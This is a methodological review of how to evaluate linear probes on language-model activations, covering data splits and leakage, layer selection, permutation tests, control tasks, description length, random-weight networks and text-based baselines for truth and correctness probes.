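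A perfect fit to the training data is also weak evidence that a probe will work on new statements. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls a new point ambiguous if its class depends on which boundary is used to separate the training data. With random labels and a large number of dimensions *D*, nearly every new point is ambiguous until the training set reaches about 2*D* points. Cover's analysis does not account for real data clustering by class or for training methods favouring some boundaries over others. These effects allow a probe trained on a few hundred statements to work on new ones, but only a test on held-out statements can show whether it does.

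*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) reports training and test scores for probes that predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from just before its first word. Vera tested three models on three benchmarks, prompting once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. Each of the 18 combinations had 200 questions, with about 120 used for training and 40 for testing. The probes combined activations from several layers, so they had tens of thousands of features.

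| Model, benchmark and prompt | Training AUROC | Test AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K, direct answer | 1.00 | 0.57 (0.37 to 0.79) |
| Mistral, ARC, direct answer | 1.00 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.95) |
| Llama, ARC, direct answer | 0.95 | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.71) |
| Qwen, ARC, direct answer | 0.95 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.91) |
| Llama, AQUA, step by step | 0.98 | 0.46 (0.30 to 0.64) |

Training AUROC was at least 0.95 for all 18 combinations, while test AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.86. The training scores did not indicate which probes would work. Only 6 of the 17 intervals that Vera could compute lie entirely above 0.5. The first interval in the table is especially wide because Mistral answered only 11 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems correctly, so a test set of 40 contains only four or five correct answers.

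### Keeping related statements on the same side of the split

Held-out statements can still resemble the training statements too closely. If a dataset has several statements about each city, a random split will put statements about the same city in both the training and test sets, and the probe can then score well by recognising cities. Researchers prevent this with a grouped split, which keeps all statements about the same entity, or from the same template, in the same set.

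*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares the two kinds of split on a dataset with several questions about each of many scientists. Under a grouped split, a small neural network that detects hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.765 on Llama's activations and 0.681 on Mistral's. Under a random split, the figures rose to 0.904 and 0.867. Some of the rise may be because the grouped figures come from cross-validation and the random ones from a single test set. A second detection method gained much less from the random split, rising from 0.908 to 0.917 on Llama, so the size of the leak depends on the classifier as well as the data.

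Leakage can also push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used nearly identical pairs of examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe at layer 8 was right 24 percent of the time, because it gave test examples the labels of their near-copies in the training set. Keeping the pairs together raised accuracy to 56 percent. Truth datasets have the same risk when they contain a true and a false version of each statement.

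Both effects appear in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), which trained probes to predict which of two replies people preferred. One probe used the difference between the two replies' activations, and each pair supplied two rows of data, the difference and its negative. A random split of the rows put negatives of training rows in the test set, and the probe scored 84.5 percent. Another probe judged each reply separately. For 74 percent of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set, and the probe scored 21.75 percent.

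Grouping does not always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports on probes that detect corrupted reasoning in solutions to problems. The data included several variants of each problem, and keeping them all in one fold changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models. But researchers can't know in advance whether grouping will matter, and a grouped split takes no extra computation. It still tests the probe on the same general kind of data, so it can't replace a transfer test.

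### Picking the best layer

Researchers sometimes compare not only layers but also token positions or attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention mechanism. The highest of many scores is partly due to luck. The table below shows the average best accuracy among probes that guess randomly and independently on two equally common classes.

| Number of probes | Best accuracy on 50 test statements | Best accuracy on 1,000 test statements |
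|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 65% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 55% |

A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 1,024 heads to probe. On a test set of 50 statements, the best probe would be about 73 percent accurate on average even if none of the heads contained any information about truth. With 1,000 test statements, this effect almost disappears.

Actual inflation is usually smaller than this, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their scores rise and fall together. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured the inflation from choosing among twelve layers by comparing the best layer's accuracy with that of a layer chosen on separate data. The average difference was between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task.

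Testing many places for a correlation can produce a finding by chance if the analysis doesn't correct for the number of tests. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analyses tested many places without this correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows the same effect in a language model with random weights. It tests many directions in each layer for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and some pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A standard correction for the number of tests would probably remove them.

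The simplest way to keep the choice of layer from inflating a probe's accuracy is to choose the layer on one set of data and measure accuracy on another. Bajwa and Poesio used only their training data to choose among 32 layers, by cross-validation that kept paired examples in the same fold. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. It used a single dataset to select the best of the 80 probes fitted on each of the six, then tested the selected probes further. Bonás and colleagues report accuracy on the same data they used to choose the layer, and warn that their intervals do not account for that choice.

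When data are scarce, nested cross-validation allows every item to serve in both selection and testing, though never in the same round. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it on 444 programming tasks to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests, before the model had written any. The procedure had four steps:

1. Set aside 20 percent of the tasks as an outer test set.
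2. Within the other 80 percent, use five-fold cross-validation to choose the best of eight layers and the strength of the penalty on large weights.
3. Refit the probe with those choices on the whole 80 percent, and score it once on the outer test set.
4. Repeat with 50 different outer splits and average the scores.

The average AUROC was 0.881. The chosen layer varied from split to split. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits. This variation made little difference here because the eight layers' individual scores ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878, but it means the result doesn't support any claim about layer 30 in particular.

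Di Cicco gives a margin of error of 0.008 for the average AUROC. That margin reflects variation among 50 splits of the same 444 tasks, and more splits would shrink it further. The margin for new tasks of the same kind is about 0.035, based on a standard approximation for AUROC applied to the 178 tasks the model passed and the 266 it failed.

### The permutation test

A permutation test measures how high a probe would score if the labels were unrelated to the activations. Unlike the binomial formula, it accounts for the probe's flexibility, the cross-validation scheme and the search over layers.

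1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels, including any choice of layer, and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the statements and leave the activations as they are.
3. Run the whole analysis again on the shuffled labels, refitting the probe, and record this "null" score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *B* null scores.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1).

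If 4 of 999 null scores are at least as high as the real probe's 72 percent, then p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles, so p can never be zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the test is valid for any number of shuffles, but that the number limits how small p can get. The smallest possible value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

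A single shuffle is only a rough check. Vera refitted each probe to shuffled labels and obtained AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.60. For Llama's step-by-step answers to GSM8K, the probe scored 0.60 with shuffled labels and 0.50 with the real ones. With 40 test questions, a probe can evidently score 0.60 by chance.

If each template contains both true and false statements, the researcher should shuffle labels within templates, so that every template keeps the same number of true and false labels. A small p-value then makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a probe that relies on a superficial cue in the wording could also produce one, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and wording too.

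To correct for searching over layers, the researcher records the highest score across all layers in each shuffle. A layer's real score then has to beat these highest chance scores. Brain researchers use the same correction. For example, *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* shuffled the labels 1,000 times and corrected its p-values using the maximum accuracy across all tests.

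### Refitting the probe and matching the baseline

Refitting a probe for every label shuffle takes longer than fitting it once and resampling only the test items, but it can produce fewer false positives. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, compared the two methods for probes that try to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Braun simulated activations with no trace of such exposure, so every significant result was a false positive. At a 5 percent significance threshold, shuffling and refitting gave false-positive rates of 2.0 to 2.5 percent, while resampling with a fixed probe gave rates of 3.0 to 8.7 percent, depending on the conditions.

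The intervals differ because a probe's score depends on its training data as well as its test data. A different training sample would have produced a different direction and a different score, and an interval for a fixed probe leaves out that variation. That interval is still valid for the narrower question of how accurate the probe is on new items, but a claim about what the activations contain needs the wider interval.

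Braun avoids most of the computing time by using ridge regression, a linear method that fits the labels as numbers. Its predictions equal a matrix multiplied by the list of labels. The matrix depends only on the activations, so it is calculated once, and each refit to shuffled labels then takes a single multiplication. With 1,000 items in each class and 2,048 coordinates, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after a setup of 6.5 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for ordinary refitting.

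Many probe results depend on the difference between two scores, such as a probe's accuracy on the real question minus its accuracy on a baseline comparison. Both scores must come from samples of the same size, because a probe trained on fewer items usually does worse. In one of Braun's two simulations, estimating the baseline from half as many items raised the false-positive rate from 6.7 percent to 21.7 percent. The other simulation showed no difference.

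The number of features in the baseline also affects the false-positive rate. When Braun simply subtracted a baseline's accuracy from the probe's best accuracy at any layer, the rate was 3 percent for a baseline with 96 features, the same number as the simulated activations, and 99 percent for one with 1,200. The extra features made the baseline harder to fit and lowered its accuracy, which made the activation probe look better by comparison.

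The baseline also has a margin of error. When Braun applied the full method to real models, one comparison gave p = 0.0075 with the baseline treated as exact. Re-estimated on different random splits, the baseline varied more than the shuffled scores did, and including that variation raised p to 0.0745.

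## Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A score that passes a permutation test on held-out statements is unlikely to be luck, but it may still reflect the probe's learning more than the model's. A probe trains on labelled examples, so it can learn patterns that the model never learned, such as which cities appear mostly in true statements.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. Their control task replaces the real tags with arbitrary ones:

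1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags more likely to come up. "Dog" might become a preposition.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings and activations, to predict the random tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

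ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe must identify each word from its activation and memorise the word's tag. This works on held-out sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
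| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network has over a million weights and the linear probe about 46,000. The network memorises random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones, so its 97.3 percent is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe also memorises a great deal. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags by 12 points but barely changed its accuracy on real ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting, did not make the neural networks more selective on tagging.

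Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and it does not measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the model. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent, and it scored 93.0 percent on the matching control task, giving a selectivity of −0.7. The control score shows that the probe can memorise very well, but not that it solved the real task by memorising.

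### A control task for truth probes

A memorisation control for truth probes needs to attach random labels to something that appears in both the training and test sets, such as a city or a template. Shuffling labels one statement at a time does not measure memorisation, because each held-out statement's label is then unrelated to anything in the training data and the probe's expected accuracy is at chance however much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang make the same distinction, and randomise tags by word rather than by example.

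Suppose a dataset has 100 cities with 20 statements about each, ten for training and ten for testing. For the control task, the researcher picks 50 cities at random and labels every statement about them "true" and every other statement "false". A probe that cannot distinguish the cities will score about 50 percent on the test statements, and one that has learned every city's label will score 100 percent. The researcher repeats this with other random selections, using the same layer, penalty and number of training statements as for the real task, and averages the scores.

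Whether a memory for cities would help on the real task depends on the dataset. If half of the statements about each city are true, it is no help at all. But suppose 70 percent of the statements are true for half of the cities, and 30 percent for the rest. The classes are still equal overall, but always guessing the more common label for each city is now 70 percent accurate. If a fraction *m* of each city's statements have its more common label, and the probe remembers that label correctly for a fraction *c* of the cities, then memory alone gives

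accuracy = cm + (1 − c)(1 − m)

The control accuracy is an estimate of *c*.

| Control accuracy | Accuracy from memory alone, m = 0.5 | Accuracy from memory alone, m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 50% | 66% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% |

A probe with 72 percent accuracy on the real task and 90 percent on the control has a selectivity of −18 points in both datasets. Memory for cities explains none of the 22 points above chance in the first dataset, but could explain about 16 of them in the second. A researcher who reports selectivity for a truth probe should therefore also report how well the city or template alone predicts the label. The formula probably overstates the effect of memory somewhat, because a city's label is harder to learn from a 70–30 mixture than from the control task's consistent labels.

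A grouped split removes this problem because the test cities are new to the probe, so control accuracy falls to chance. It also limits what a truth probe can learn by itself, since labelled statements about Chicago and Lyon contain no information about where Nairobi is.

### Controls that shuffle every label

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) probed 12 language models for the beliefs of characters in short stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The probe takes the activation at the end of a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and predicts whether Noor believes it. For Llama-2-13B, accuracy reached about 80 percent.

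As a first control, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, and these probes performed at chance. The researchers concluded that their original probes were not relying on spurious correlations. But they shuffled the labels one statement at a time, so a probe that memorises easily or relies on a cue in the wording would also have performed at chance in this control.

In their second, more informative control, they reduced each activation to its first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A linear probe on ten components has 11 adjustable numbers, compared with up to 16,385 for the full probes, so it can memorise far less. The smaller probes generally kept most of the original accuracy, so memorisation is a less likely explanation. A wording cue could still remain after the reduction if it accounts for much of the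 variation in the activations.

*CARD* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, also shuffled labels at random and reported the result as selectivity. Its probes for true and false beliefs scored 92 to 100 percent with real labels and 48 to 51 percent with shuffled ones, for a selectivity of 43.0 to 50.5 points. Because the shuffled score is at chance by construction, this figure is just the margin over guessing. It isn't comparable with the 26 points Hewitt and Liang found for their linear probe, because a probe could learn their control task.

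### Should researchers penalise memorisation?

Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by their selectivity. They point out that the ideal method for a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to favour such probes, since memorisation is part of knowing a language. They also object that control tasks remove ambiguity by giving each word only one tag, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

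"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" argues for keeping the real labels and changing the activations instead. Its "control function" replaces each word's activation with a fixed vector that depends only on the word, and the paper measures how much more information the original activation provides about the label. It tests BERT, another early language model, on 11 languages, with fastText word vectors as the control. For parts of speech, BERT's activations provided more information than the word vectors in only five languages, and the gain was always less than 9 percent of the total uncertainty. Knowing the word is nearly enough to know its part of speech, so a high score on this task is weak evidence that a model uses context. For truth probes, a predictor given only the city a statement is about is a similar control.

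Pimentel and colleagues also reject the choice between "the activations encode the property" and "the probe learned the task" as a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend it with an equation for the probe's loss, the average penalty that logistic regression minimises:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and I(T; R) is the information the activation provides about the label. KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones. A low loss can therefore mean that the activation is informative or that the probe has learned to use it well.

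This distinction matters when comparing layers, since a probe may score higher on one layer only because it fitted that layer better. But KL is never negative, so the loss on new data can fall below H(T) only if the activation contains some information about T. Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right to recommend the best available probe for showing that a property is decodable, though a simple probe trained on few labels is still better evidence that the model computed the property.

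Zhu and Rudzicz also show that, in theory, selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' measure have nearly the same error if both use loss rather than accuracy. Their experiments support this less clearly. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this strong agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of the same measure had similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But these correlations are weak in absolute terms, so the two measures could often rank probes differently.

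### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

If a control task measured only the probe's capacity, a given probe would score about the same on any model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this with GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. It compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which trains vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

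| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |

All three methods were less accurate on the random tags when the network had random weights. Training GPT-2 had evidently made even arbitrary tags easier to learn from its activations, perhaps because the words were easier to identify. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

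The two tests also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the random network, its accuracy on the real tags barely beats the majority baseline of 12.6 percent, which suggests that it learns the least. Li and colleagues favour the second interpretation but say that the result needs further study. Prompting works through the network's own layers, so its low accuracy may instead mean that random weights prevent it from learning anything.

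The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4 points). They suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer and that the probe uses their identity to predict parts of speech. A difference in selectivity is easier to interpret when two probes use the same activations, because the difference must then come from the probes.

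### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data or numbers of weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one measure, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, each label takes one bit if there are two classes. With a probe, a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gave that label, so good predictions make the message shorter.

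The receiver also needs the probe. One method, the variational code, adds the cost of sending the probe's weights. The other, the online code, avoids sending them:

1. Send a small first block of labels at full cost.
2. Have the sender and receiver each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use this probe to encode the next block.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the labels have been sent.

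Suppose a researcher sends the labels of 800 statements, half of them true, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. With a probe that is right 72 percent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.72, each label takes 0.855 bits on average. If a probe is this good after training on the first 100 labels, the message takes 100 + 700 × 0.855 = 699 bits. If another probe stays at chance until it has trained on 400 labels, the message takes 400 + 400 × 0.855 = 742 bits. Both probes end with 72 percent accuracy, but the first saves 101 of the 800 bits needed without a probe, and the second saves 58.

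Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a probe with two hidden layers. The online code gave these lengths:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
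| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took about 75 percent more bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags took fewer bits in all ten. Their variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. For the word vectors, it kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

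A short code shows that the labels are easy to learn from the activations, but a wording cue that matches the labels can be easy to learn too. A weak probe also can't shorten the code much, since classifications with 72 percent accuracy supply only about a seventh of the information in the labels. Overconfidence can cancel even that reduction, because if a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, that one label takes 6.6 bits to encode.

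### Networks with random weights

A different kind of control keeps the real labels and randomises the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher fits the same probe to many copies of the model with random weights and counts how many score at least as high as the trained model. That count gives a p-value, using the same formula as in a permutation test. The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each.

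The first experiment used probes to predict whether each of 1,000 film-review sentences was positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over the sentence. Probes at every layer clearly beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on networks with random weights. Even in a random network, each word starts with its own vector, so a sentence's average activation carries traces of its words, and the probe can learn from the labels that words like "wonderful" tend to be positive. BERT's training may still have added something, since the trained model's advantage over the random networks tended to grow in the later layers.

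The second experiment predicted parts of speech from BERT's activations on 500 sentences. Only the middle layers scored significantly higher than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than against the majority baseline. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of that information is available from the words themselves and survives processing by a random network.

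The third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, as it processed their names. Here the random networks kept the trained model's word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above. The measure was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the trained layers improved this only slightly, so most of the location information the probe found was already in the word vectors. Random layers reduced R² to about 0.38 by the end of the network. In the final layers, the trained model's R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random networks, partly because the random networks differed so little from one another.

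Trained and random networks can represent a property more differently than a small gap in probe accuracy suggests. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, a linear probe scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained layer. Voita and Titov found a similar pattern when they compared the first layer of ELMo with that of a randomised version. Accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8 percent for the trained model and 95.7 percent for the random one, but the online code was 53 percent longer for the random model.

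The different controls measure different things:

| What the researcher randomises | What the resulting score measures |
|---|---|
| The label of each statement separately | How high the probe can score by chance |
| One label for each city or template | How well the probe can recognise and memorise cities or templates |
| All of the model's weights | How well the probe can do using the input and the network's architecture, without anything the model learned |
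| The weights above the word vectors | How well the probe can do using the learned word vectors, without the trained layers above them |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing the model with partly trained versions of itself, which can show when a property became decodable. It suggests randomly rotating the activations too, but this is less useful for measuring a linear probe's accuracy, because a probe trained with the usual penalty on squared weights can rotate its weights to match and make exactly the same predictions.

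Random networks are a useful comparison for truth probes because they contain no factual knowledge. Suppose a truth probe scores 72 percent on equal numbers of true and false statements about unseen cities, while probes on copies of the model with random weights average 66 percent. The random copies' 16 points above chance must come from patterns in the statements, such as their wording, so at most six points depend on the model's training. Even those six may not reflect knowledge of which statements are true. Training also teaches a model which words commonly occur together, so the probe may be detecting familiar phrasing.

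## Could the same score be reached without reading the model's activations?

Besides randomising the model's weights, a researcher can predict the labels without the probed model's activations, using, for example, the wording of the statements or a different model's activations. If this baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score does not support some of the claims researchers base on it.

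| Baseline that matches the probe | Claim that the score no longer supports |
|---|---|
| Surface features of the text, such as length or word choice | The model has worked out something about the statement's meaning |
| Difficulty of the question | The probe detects whether the model knows this particular answer |
| A separate text encoder | The probed model adds something to what a general text encoder represents |
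| Another model's activations | The probe reads something specific to the probed model |
| The probed model's own output probabilities | The model knows more than its output reveals |

These claims could still be true if the baseline matches the probe's score, because the two may use different information. A researcher can check this by training one classifier on both the activations and the baseline's inputs. A score higher than the baseline's would mean that the activations add useful information.

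### Surface features of the text

True and false statements often differ in more than truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that natural text mixes truth with style, topic and frequency in the training data. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tended to be longer, and that length alone often detected them at least as well as more sophisticated methods did.

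Researchers have used three ways to check whether a probe relies on length. Di Cicco compared the code-correctness probe, which had an AUROC of 0.881, with a baseline that used only prompt length and scored 0.657. Di Cicco also fitted a straight line between prompt length and each coordinate of the activations, then subtracted the fitted values so that a probe could not read the length directly. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead compares responses of similar length. Its probe detects claims in a response that the source text does not support. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 under this comparison, so length explains little of its success.

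*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a stronger baseline, classifiers trained on short word sequences from Marks and Tegmark's statements. After training on statements about cities, including negated ones, the baseline was 50 percent accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations. The published probes for two Llama-2 models were 96 and 99 percent accurate on the same test, so short word sequences cannot explain their success.

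The result was very different on another pair of datasets, where the baseline trained on "x is larger than y" statements got every "x is smaller than y" statement wrong, because any two numbers that make the first form true make the second false. The published probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 got only 7 percent of these statements right, much as if it had learned the wording too. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model got 55 percent right.

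Surface features are especially informative when a model writes its own answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small Qwen3 models to write the conclusion that followed from a list of premises. They trained probes to predict whether the conclusion was correct, and compared them with a baseline that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When answers were labeled correct or incorrect by keyword matching, the baseline and the probes performed similarly in transfer tests, with AUROCs of 0.870 for the baseline and 0.856 for the probes.

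Two stronger language models then judged the answers again. Under their strict labels, the baseline for Qwen3-4B scored 0.947 and the probe scored 0.818. Combining the activations with the ten features did not improve the score. This was because the models being tested often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a reader could see from an answer's form that it was probably wrong.

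The keyword labels had also made the probes look better than they were. Whether an answer contains certain keywords depends on its wording, so a probe can predict the label from activations that reflect the wording, even if they contain no information about correctness. Villuri and colleagues conclude that this kind of experiment can't show that a model has hidden knowledge, though the activations may still contain some.

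### The difficulty of the question

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting that a question is hard. In an extreme example from Kazei, Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered 239 of 296 questions about facts from before a cutoff date, but only one of 488 about later events. A rule that predicts success on every earlier question and failure on every later one is 92.6 percent accurate. Kazei's correctness probe for this model was 94.3 percent accurate, only 1.7 points better.

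Kazei compared each probe with four baselines that did not use activations. The first used the words of the question. The second used simple features of the question, such as its length and any year it mentioned. The third added the question's subject, and the fourth added a label for its expected difficulty. The table gives the strongest baseline in each case, with differences calculated before rounding.

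| Model and questions | Probe | Majority baseline | Strongest question baseline | Points the probe adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, all questions | 82.4% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, all questions | 89.7% | 68.1% | 88.0% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, all questions | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, obscure earlier questions | 80.5% | 66.7% | 83.0% | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, all earlier questions | 85.2% | 80.7% | 79.4% | 4.4 |

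For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's lead shrank from 12.4 points over the majority baseline to 2.4 points, which is less than the 3.1-point standard deviation of its accuracy across folds. By contrast, the refusal probe described earlier kept a lead of 7.4 points over the best question baseline.

In the last row, the majority baseline beats all four question baselines. Llama answered 80.7 percent of the earlier questions correctly, so a probe with 85.2 percent accuracy beats the majority baseline by only 4.4 points, or about 13 questions out of 296. Kazei resampled the questions to estimate the probe's gain over the word-based baseline. The interval ran from −2.0 to 8.5 points, so the gain may be zero.

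The correctness probes did better on PopQA and TriviaQA, two public sets of trivia questions. For both sets, Kazei excluded refusals and used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the majority baseline was 50 percent.

| Model and questions | Probe | Strongest question baseline | Points the probe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, PopQA | 79.2% | 75.9% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 69.4% | 60.0% | 9.4 |
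| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 74.2% | 56.5% | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 82.4% | 61.6% | 20.8 |

Llama's probe scores 74 percent on TriviaQA and Qwen's scores 79 percent on PopQA, but Llama's adds more than five times as many points over its baseline. The lower score can therefore be better evidence about a model's activations. Kazei suggests that Llama's training may explain the difference, because it included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it tended to get wrong. Size is a less likely explanation, since a Qwen model larger than Llama gained much less on PopQA. The baselines are hand-made, however, and Kazei notes that a better text classifier might beat them.

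Difficulty also predicted success in the experiment with written conclusions. Four features, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted it better than every probe that Villuri and colleagues trained on the activations just before the answer.

### Text encoders and other models

A text encoder is a model that turns a passage into a vector, usually for search or classification. It can represent meaning that word counts miss, so it may be a stronger baseline. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used the encoder E5 as a baseline for probes that predict which capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 79.1 percent accurate, while E5 and two word-based baselines each scored about 62 percent. The probe evidently used more than the wording. For a truth probe, however, an encoder is a demanding baseline only if its vectors encode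 the relevant facts.

*Grounding Probes* detected unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.894 without reading the activations of the model that wrote them. It used activations from a different "observer" model. If a probe on the writing model's own activations reached the same score, that would not show that those activations contained any special information about the model's errors.

If a probe scores equally well on another model's activations, how much that matters depends on the claim. Two models can both represent the fact that Chicago is in the United States, so a truth probe should work on either, and its success on one isn't evidence that the other doesn't represent the fact. But a claim that a probe reads what a particular model represents needs evidence that can't come from another model's activations.

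*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested how well language models predict whether their own answers and those of other models are correct. It found no systematic advantage for a model predicting its own correctness.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, gave the same questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the answer. For each model, they trained one probe on its own activations to predict whether it would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained other probes to predict the same labels from the activations of the other two models and of a text encoder.

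On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's in predicting its success. However, any two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. A probe on Llama's activations could therefore predict Qwen's success partly by detecting whether Llama would answer correctly.

To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Probes on the model's own activations then had a small advantage in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but not in mathematics. When they repeated the analysis with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, included, the advantage averaged over layers was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and was mostly not significant on the third factual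 dataset, Mintaka.

The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and became consistent about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. That would make sense if the advantage came from a model retrieving, or failing to retrieve, a particular fact.

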